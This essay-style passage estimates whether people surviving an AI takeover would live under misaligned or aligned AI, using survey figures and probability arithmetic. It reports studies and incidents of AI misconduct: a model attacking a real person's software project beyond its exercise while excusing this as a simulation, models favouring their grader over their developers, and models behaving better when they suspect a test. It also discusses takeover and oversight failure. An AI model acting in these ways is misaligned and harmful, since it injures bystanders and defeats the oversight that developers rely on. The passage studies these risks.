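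Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new sets of training examples to produce small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. A commenter on the paper thought the original headline results depended on hand-picked test questions, and considered the 4–6% from the cleanest replications unremarkable. The newer models show that the effect can be strong, but not how often it would arise in ordinary training.

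*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers an explanation for the spread. A model can learn to behave badly on only one subject, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the effect.

The published percentages count misaligned answers of every sort, not just hostile ones. A peer reviewer of the original research complained that its category mixed models that would harm people as a means to something else with models whose goal was the harm itself. But the answers that researchers quote sound much more like hatred or a lust for power than indifference, since a model with no interest in people would have no particular reason to bring up enslaving them.

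These experiments make pure indifference to people look a little less likely, at least for an AI that goes wrong in this way, because its attitude might come from the villains in its training data. They are also a reason to put the chance of hostile motives causing extinction somewhat above Greenblatt's 4%. But an AI that wants to enslave people has to keep some of them alive. Greenblatt would count them as survivors, but Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had not survived, because slaves can't make meaningful choices about their lives.

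### When the victim is a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to compromise a stranger's software project and reasoned that the stranger was part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

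In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst run without an internet connection. On long tasks, an AI agent periodically condenses its history into a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whom it would harm.

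After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three runs out of 25.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked often in situations where they said attacking would hurt someone. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, the gap showed up clearly in only three models, all made by Anthropic.

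The team also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted the final step, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
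| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect record, but mostly because it thought an attack wouldn't work. The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had become kinder or merely more suspicious.

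The researchers think Mythos 5 was mainly trying to finish its task. Anthropic reached a similar view of earlier incidents, describing its models as reckless, meaning willing to do harm to get a task done. This behavior looks more like that of Soares's indifferent AI than that of the models in the fine-tuning experiments, which wanted to dominate people.

But the replay required more concern for people than an AI would need to spare them after a takeover. By calling off the attack, the model might have failed its task altogether and lost nearly everything it was working for. An AI that spared people after a takeover might lose only a billionth of what it was working for, so a model could easily go through with the attack in the replay and still spare people in that situation. Researchers could test for this smaller concern by giving a model a harmless way to complete its task, making that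 way slightly longer each time, and measuring how much extra work the model would do to avoid hurting someone.

The excuses are harder to dismiss. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and often inferred that the project's owner must also be an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the owner wasn't real. An AI with some concern for people might argue its way around that concern in the same way, perhaps by deciding that stored brain scans count as survivors. Self-deception is another reason why a caring AI might still let people die, in addition to the impatience, competition and neglect that Greenblatt lists.

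### Models that side with their grader

In much of its training, a modern model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever scores well. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run that included no safety training.

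| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes shifted the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The average across 14 coding tests showed the same trend, where the documents concerned trivial matters such as which quotation marks the grader preferred. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities and did not mention the grader, the effect changed little during training.

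These versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and a model may care about graders only in some settings. The test can also give misleading results. One model chose what users wanted because it guessed that graders would reward this.

A motive of this kind offers people little protection after a takeover. Højmark and colleagues point out that once no grader is present, nothing ties the model's behaviour to its developers' intentions. A model that wants a high score could seize the scoring system and award itself one, and people would then matter to it only as a threat to that score. An AI that wanted approval from something like a human judge might keep a few people, but it could get more approval from creatures like those in AI 2027, which are bred to approve of everything. A model that pleased its graders only to protect some other goal would have no reason to continue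 once they had lost their power over it.

A misaligned AI might behave well for longer if it suspected that a grader was still watching. Matolcsi's simulations rest on a similar hope. The British tests give it some support, since models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. But a model can also take a simulation as permission. Mythos 5 excused its behavior by saying that its victim wasn't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and still attempted the attack in 32%. For a simulation to restrain an AI, the AI has to think that someone outside is judging how it treats the people inside, not just that its world may be fake.

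### From today's models to a far more capable one

None of these experiments gave a model the choices it would have after a takeover. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a college friend, apparently kind and ethical, who said that if he had enough power, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter engineered to feel as much pleasure as possible. His everyday behaviour would not have revealed this, because he never had the power to do it.

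The essay is still fairly hopeful. Models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming, which suggests they learn the general idea. The essay also argues that no AI has to make one enormous leap, because a trustworthy AI that is only slightly less capable could train and check each new generation. A commenter objected that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks and that checking alignment research is much harder than checking code. The evidence about languages seems to me a weak guide to how a model would act with absolute power, since a model gains nothing by ignoring instructions just because they are in French.

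Testing what a model would want after reflecting on its goals is harder still, but two results give a hint. When models compared the lives of people of different nationalities, reasoning before answering made their stated values more equal. In the hacking task, the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more likely it became to say that its victim was simulated. More thought seems to have helped in the first case, where nothing depended on the answer, and hurt in the second, where the answer could keep the model from its goal. A superintelligence deciding what it owed to people would also have a goal that the answer could obstruct, with billions of stars at stake. It would presumably not mistake a real person for a simulated one, but intelligence is less of a safeguard against choosing a definition of "person" or "harm" that suited its goal.

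The exchange rates between nationalities should hardly change anyone's estimate of survival, because they depend so much on the wording. The replay deserves more weight because it measured conduct. It is a reason to raise the estimated chance that an AI has some concern for people but fails to act on it. If that chance were 40% instead of Greenblatt's 20%, the probability of a motive strong enough to save people would fall from 68% to 51%. The o3 result matters mainly for its direction, because a future AI able to take over will probably have had far more of the training that made o3 side with its grader. Any regard for people it absorbed from human writing would have to survive that training.

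## Are survivors likelier under a misaligned AI or an aligned one?

Estimating the chance that people would survive a takeover isn't enough to tell whether an aligned or a misaligned AI would be in charge in most of the futures that contain people. Readers argued about this in 2021 in the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, in which the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes asked whether the future would be good or terrible if humanity avoided extinction.

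### The disagreement of 2021

One commenter thought the most likely future with people in it was one where a single, nearly aligned AI controls the world and causes a great deal of suffering. Another was surprised that anyone would expect unaligned AI to be more common than aligned AI in futures where humanity survives. The reply was that alignment is finicky and has a "deep pit around the peak", meaning that the best possible AI is only a small error away from some of the worst.

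The sceptic replied that failed attempts at alignment typically go wrong in one of two ways. The AI might pursue a stand-in for what people want, such as switching on its own reward signal, or training might produce a "daemon", a process inside the system with alien goals. Because "person" is a complicated concept, neither sort of AI would have goals firmly tied to it, and both would usually leave a universe without people.

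But if both failures end in extinction, they are irrelevant to what the futures with survivors look like. When someone pointed this out in a reply, the sceptic turned to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information, which here is that people survived. The sceptic argued that people certainly survive under an aligned AI and very rarely under a misaligned one. Since the chance of achieving alignment is "not that low", the sceptic concluded, most futures with survivors should have an aligned AI.

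The other side accepted the theorem but argued that full alignment is a very narrow outcome with many near misses, in which the AI keeps people alive but denies them something they value. It questioned whether an AI aligned enough to spare people would have a better than even chance of getting the rest right, since missing one or two values could be enough to make life bad. A later comment traced the disagreement to two guesses, that full alignment is extremely unlikely and that many near misses don't kill everyone.

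Suppose developers build a fully aligned AI in 2 futures out of 100, a nearly aligned AI that spares people in 5, and an AI that kills everyone in the other 93. People survive in seven futures, and the AI is only nearly aligned in five of those, or 71%. If developers instead achieve full alignment in 30 futures and the nearly aligned AI still spares people in 5, the share falls to 14%. Both results follow correctly from Bayes' theorem, but the theorem can't determine which starting probabilities are closer to the truth.

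It is harder to say whether an AI that spares people would also learn the rest of our values. If there are seven others and it has a 90% chance of learning each, it would learn all seven only 48% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. They probably aren't. Developers who know how to give an AI one human value reliably would presumably know how to give it others, which would make its chance of learning all seven higher than 48%.

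Another participant in the discussion expected most terrible futures to end in extinction fairly quickly, because people would be a burden in any ruthless struggle for power. On this view, people survive only if the AIs have some constraint against wiping them out, which is a partial form of alignment. This supports the case for near misses, but it doesn't account for an AI that spares people as part of a bargain with someone else.

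### Counting the futures with survivors

Let t be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, s the chance that anyone survives if it does, and a the chance that anyone survives if it doesn't. The chance of a takeover with survivors is s × t. The chance of no takeover, with survivors, is a × (1 − t). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a future with people in it is one where misaligned AI rules:

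odds = (s × t) ÷ (a × (1 − t))

The two kinds of future are equally common when the odds are 1, so that s × t = a × (1 − t). Solving for t gives the break-even point:

t = a ÷ (a + s)

Takeovers account for most of the futures with survivors only if t is higher than this.

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, so s is 0.75. If we assume for now that somebody always survives when there is no takeover, a is 1 and the break-even point is 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%. If the chance of a takeover is 35%, then 350 of every 1,000 futures contain one, and about 262 of those have survivors. The other 650 futures all have survivors. Misaligned AI is therefore in control in about 262 of the 912 futures with survivors, or 29%.

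Someone much more pessimistic might put the chance of a takeover at 99% and the chance that anyone survives it at 5%. Of 1,000 futures, 990 contain a takeover, and about 50 of those have survivors. Only 10 futures avoid a takeover, so misaligned AI rules about 83% of the futures with people in them, even though it kills everyone in 95% of takeovers.

| Chance that anyone survives a takeover (s) | Break-even chance of takeover | Share of surviving futures under misaligned AI if t = 35% | If t = 90% | If t = 99% |
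|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 29% | 87% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 21% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 3% | 31% | 83% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.5% | 8% | 50% |

None of these results makes a takeover safer. In the pessimist's case, people have a 5% chance of surviving if misaligned AI takes over and are certain to survive if it doesn't. A takeover makes survival less likely if s is below a, regardless of t. A government deciding whether to risk a takeover should therefore compare s with a. The share of surviving futures under each kind of AI shows which kind survivors would probably live under. That matters to someone planning for life after a takeover, but it isn't a reason to accept one.

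### One person's chances

A person's own chances also depend on how many people survive. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, so for a randomly chosen person s is about 0.5. The break-even chance of a takeover then rises to 67%. If the chance of a takeover is 35%, a person who lives through this period has a 21% chance of ending up under misaligned AI, compared with the 29% found by counting whole futures.

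The gap can be far wider. If takeovers happen half the time and the AI always keeps 8,000 of eight billion people alive, then every future has survivors, and half of those futures have a misaligned AI in charge. But each person has only a one in a million chance of surviving a takeover, so someone who is still alive can be almost certain that no takeover happened.

Turchin uses an idea called quantum immortality to consider what a survivor should expect. According to this idea, if every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, people will only ever experience the branches in which they live. Turchin argues that they should mostly expect to find themselves where AI is aligned or doesn't exist, since those branches contain most of their surviving selves. But someone who has already seen an AI catastrophe begin should expect many others to survive too, perhaps half of humanity, because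 a larger group of survivors is more likely to include any given individual.

Turchin's first conclusion doesn't depend on quantum immortality, but it holds only if takeovers are fairly uncommon. If a takeover were 90% likely and a person had a 50% chance of surviving one, that person, if still alive later, would have an 82% chance of living under misaligned AI. Applying the formula to branches also requires knowing how many of them contain a takeover, and as Soares argued, we can't infer that from a person's confidence.

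If a large and a small group of survivors are equally likely beforehand, a person who survives is more likely to be in the large one. Suppose a takeover is equally likely to leave 1% or 90% of people alive. A person who survives it has a 90 in 91 chance of being in the second kind of future. This is no reason for comfort before a takeover, when the same person would have only about a 45% chance of surviving.

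Turchin adds that much depends on what makes a future person the same as a present one. If identity requires continuous experience, someone already caught in the disaster remains in it, probably injured and among a shrinking number of survivors. If having the same thoughts is enough, most minds that qualify are in worlds where AI was never a danger. Few people are confident in either theory, and using the formula doesn't require choosing one.

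### How safe people are without a takeover

Humanity could die out even under an aligned AI, contrary to what the sceptic in 2021 assumed. An aligned AI only does what some people want, and people sometimes want to fight wars. An AI that obeyed every instruction would also obey someone who asked for a plague. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that whether or not superintelligence escapes control, its basic danger is the power it confers, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. Nielsen adds that much alignment research brings that power sooner.

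In 2023, Christiano roughly estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover and a further 9% chance that most people die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, for example in a more destructive war or through terrorism. If takeovers happen in 22 futures out of 100, those other deaths fall among the remaining 78, so most people die in roughly one in nine futures without a takeover. If survival means that most people live, the chance of survival without a takeover is about 88%.

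The chance that at least someone lives is higher. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. In the institute's 2022 tournament, extinction made up at most about a quarter of the risk of AI catastrophe. If the same fraction applied to catastrophes of every kind, the chance of extinction would be around 4%. Even if none of that risk came from takeovers, *a* would still be about 95%, and Greenblatt's break-even point would fall only from 57% to 56%.

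This is a rough check, since it combines medians from different groups and stops at 2100, but small changes in a hardly affect the result. A takeover would be safer than no takeover only if a, the chance of survival without one, were lower than s, the chance of survival after one. On Greenblatt's figures, humanity would have to die out in more than a quarter of the futures where it kept misaligned AI from seizing power.

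Tyranny is a different kind of danger, because a tyrant rarely wants everyone dead. Barnes observed that society currently reflects many people's values, which together tend to be more moderate than a random individual's, and that AI might let a single sociopath decide instead. The experts on the 2026 panel thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there would be a roughly 25% chance of at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040. People under an AI-backed dictatorship would be alive but might have no meaningful choices, so a strict definition of survival lowers both a and s. If a fell to 80% and s to 25%, for instance, the break-even point would be 76%.

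### Losing control to obedient machines

People might also lose control of the world without any AI disobeying its makers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and pay for labour has long been about 60% of economic output.

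If AIs do nearly all the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Firms that insist on human managers lose business to firms that don't. Young people and employers expect automation and stop investing in human skills, which speeds up automation. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies that benefit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion.

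Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today through investments or welfare payments, but AIs make nearly all the decisions and most economic activity has nothing to do with human needs. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that feed people disappear because serving AIs is more profitable. They conclude that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not prevent disempowerment, which could plausibly lead to extinction.

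Relative disempowerment doesn't change a, because everyone lives. The extreme version would lower a, but extinction seems much less likely than widespread poverty. An AI that really served its owner would warn that food was running short, but according to the paper, competition punishes anyone who acts on such a warning. That is convincing for a firm that has to beat its rivals, but a landowner who only wants to grow food can ignore competition unless taxes or rising prices force a sale. For humanity to die out, every owner and every government would have to fail to act on the warning.

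In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues' work on survival, Vredenburgh separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt disaster, such as a nuclear war, that someone with central control can set off. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller changes. The formula handles decisive risks more easily, because a takeover either happens or doesn't, whereas gradual disempowerment might not happen at any particular time.

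It is also unclear whether gradual disempowerment counts as a future under aligned or misaligned AI. The AIs follow their developers' wishes, so Greenblatt would not call it a takeover, but people still lose control of the future. In the earlier example, 262 futures have survivors of a takeover and 650 have no takeover. If 200 of those 650 end in peaceful disempowerment and are counted as futures under misaligned AI, the misaligned share rises from 262 of 912 (29%) to 462 of 912 (51%), even though no prediction has changed.

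### Futures without a powerful AI

Many futures without an AI takeover may also have no aligned AI. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Haggstrom names three main ways to avoid a catastrophe: a technical obstacle could halt progress before AIs can overpower humanity, alignment could turn out to be much easier than expected, or governments could stop the race to superintelligence. Only the second necessarily involves a powerful aligned AI. These routes can also combine. For example, an obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070, giving researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem.

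Cappelen and colleagues use a similar list to estimate the chance of disaster. They treat technical barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight as four layers of protection, and ask how likely each is to work if the ones before it have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance. Of 1,000 futures, humanity survives in 500 because of technical barriers, 250 because of a ban, 125 because of alignment and about 62 because of oversight. The remaining 62 or so end in disaster. Of the futures in which humanity survives, 80% have no extremely powerful AI and only 13% are due to alignment. Some of the AIs in that 13% would still be misaligned, because the paper uses the word "alignment" loosely.

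The first two layers are unlikely to stay that dependable for long. A ban would have to hold for thousands of years, even though countries and companies would gain by breaking it. Technical barriers would have to stop more than superintelligence, since millions of AIs with roughly human ability could also be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons. Haggstrom sees no strong reason to expect progress to level off soon, though it might. If barriers and a ban each had a 10% chance of working, and the other two layers each still had a 50% chance, alignment would account for about half of the futures in which humanity survives.

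Oversight must keep a misaligned AI contained indefinitely. If the AI had a 1% chance of escaping and taking over each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. The paper argues more generally that safeguards must become more reliable as AIs become more powerful. *What are the odds?* (2025) treats the relations between the layers as a further source of uncertainty in the estimate. For instance, the same dishonest AI could get past both alignment training and oversight, so two layers that look separate might fail together.

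Leaving out the futures in which nobody builds a powerful AI can change the answer considerably. Suppose that out of 1,000 futures, 350 contain a takeover, 400 never have a powerful AI, 100 have a misaligned AI that people keep under control permanently, and 150 have an aligned AI. As before, there are survivors in about 262 of the takeover futures and in all the others.

| Takeovers with survivors, compared with | Number of other futures | Share that are takeovers |
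|---|---|---|
| All futures without a takeover | 650 | 29% |
| Only those with a powerful AI | 250 | 51% |
| Only those with an aligned AI | 150 | 64% |

So a 35% chance of takeover can be enough to put most survivors under misaligned AI if powerful AI might never be built. The break-even point of 57% is still correct, but t must be the chance of a takeover given that somebody builds a powerful AI. In this example that is 350 out of 600, or 58%. An estimate of takeover "by 2040" has a similar flaw, because a takeover in 2041 would count as a safe future.

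### What published estimates imply

Most published figures don't measure t. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the probability of "doom", including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 46% from Christiano and more than 95% from Yudkowsky. It warns that some people use the word to mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment, and that many give no date.

Christiano's 46% shows why it matters what an estimate measures. It was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for everything else. He expected most people to die in about half of all takeovers. Out of 100 futures, then, most people would die in 11 with a takeover and 9 without one. Most people would survive in the other 80, and 11 of those,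 or 14%, would have had a takeover. Anyone who used 46% as the chance of a takeover, with the same even chance of surviving one and no other dangers, would get 30% instead.

Surveys often combine extinction with disempowerment in a single question. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that it asked about such outcomes in four ways, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The wording made little difference to the median, but answers to a combined question don't give separate chances for extinction and disempowerment.

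*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a slightly different version of the original question, put to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers vary far less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much the same human writing, so they are far from being 241 independent forecasts.

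The next table shows what these answers would imply if a is 1 and s is Greenblatt's 75%. The first calculation assumes that people counted every takeover as severe disempowerment, so their answer is t. The second assumes that they counted only takeovers that cause extinction. On Greenblatt's figures, a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, so t would be four times their answer.

| Survey answer | Share of surviving futures under misaligned AI if the answer means any takeover | If it means only extinction |
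|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median: 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Language models, median: 10% | 8% | 33% |
| AI researchers, mean: 16.2% | 13% | 58% |
| Harvard audience, midpoint of median range: 50% | 43% | Impossible, since t would be 200% |

The researchers' mean answer supports opposite conclusions depending on how they read the question. They may not have had either reading clearly in mind. Some might also have left out a takeover that allowed people comfortable lives, because they didn't consider it severe.

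Low estimates can have the same ambiguity. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who gives a 2.6% chance of "extinction from misalignment" and then describes it as the chance that AI kills everyone or leaves the world out of human hands. If 2.6% is the chance of any takeover, misaligned AI would be in charge in only about 2% of the futures with survivors, even with s at 75%.

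Estimates of extinction alone are clearer, but they reveal little about survivors without a value for s. For a given risk of extinction, a takeover must be more likely if more takeovers leave survivors. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Suppose the chance is exactly 10% and all of it comes from takeover. If 75% of takeovers leave survivors, the chance of a takeover must be 40%, and misaligned AI rules a third of the futures that still contain people. If only 5% leave survivors, the chance of a takeover is about 10.5%, and misaligned AI rules just 0.6% of the futures that still contain people.

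As of March 2026, members of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If all three represent extinction through takeover, and s is again 75%, the chance of a takeover is 12%. Misaligned AI would then rule about 9% of the futures with survivors.

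At the other extreme, MIRI's *The Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments intervene to halt AI development. If Yudkowsky is right that the chance of doom is at least 95%, and doom means extinction through takeover, people survive in at most 5 futures out of 100. Most of those 5 involve a takeover only if more than about 2.6% of takeovers leave someone alive. If only half a percent did, which would fit Yudkowsky's pessimism, nine out of ten futures with survivors would still have no takeover. The near-miss view from 2021 therefore depends on two beliefs that people don't often hold together: that alignment will almost certainly fail, and that failure often leaves people alive.

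Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents them as measurements, and putting them into a formula doesn't make them more reliable. The formula is still useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent. For example, a person can't consistently believe that 75% of takeovers leave survivors and that the chance of extinction through takeover is 50%.

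Opinion polls can't supply a value for t. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of people in one poll saw at least a moderate risk. That is the share of people who are worried, and it could be the same whether they thought the chance of disaster was 5% or 50%.

Taking t from one writer and s from another is also a mistake, because people who think a takeover is likely tend to think it would be deadly. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. The hopeful view puts the chance of a takeover (t) at 10% and the chance of surviving it (s) at 75%, while the gloomy view puts them at 95% and 2%. If we average t and s separately and then apply the formula, misaligned AI is in charge in 30% of the futures with survivors. If we instead work out the futures under each view and then average those, the share is only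 9%. The second method is correct. Few futures have survivors if the gloomy view is true, so the hopeful view is true in most of the futures that do.
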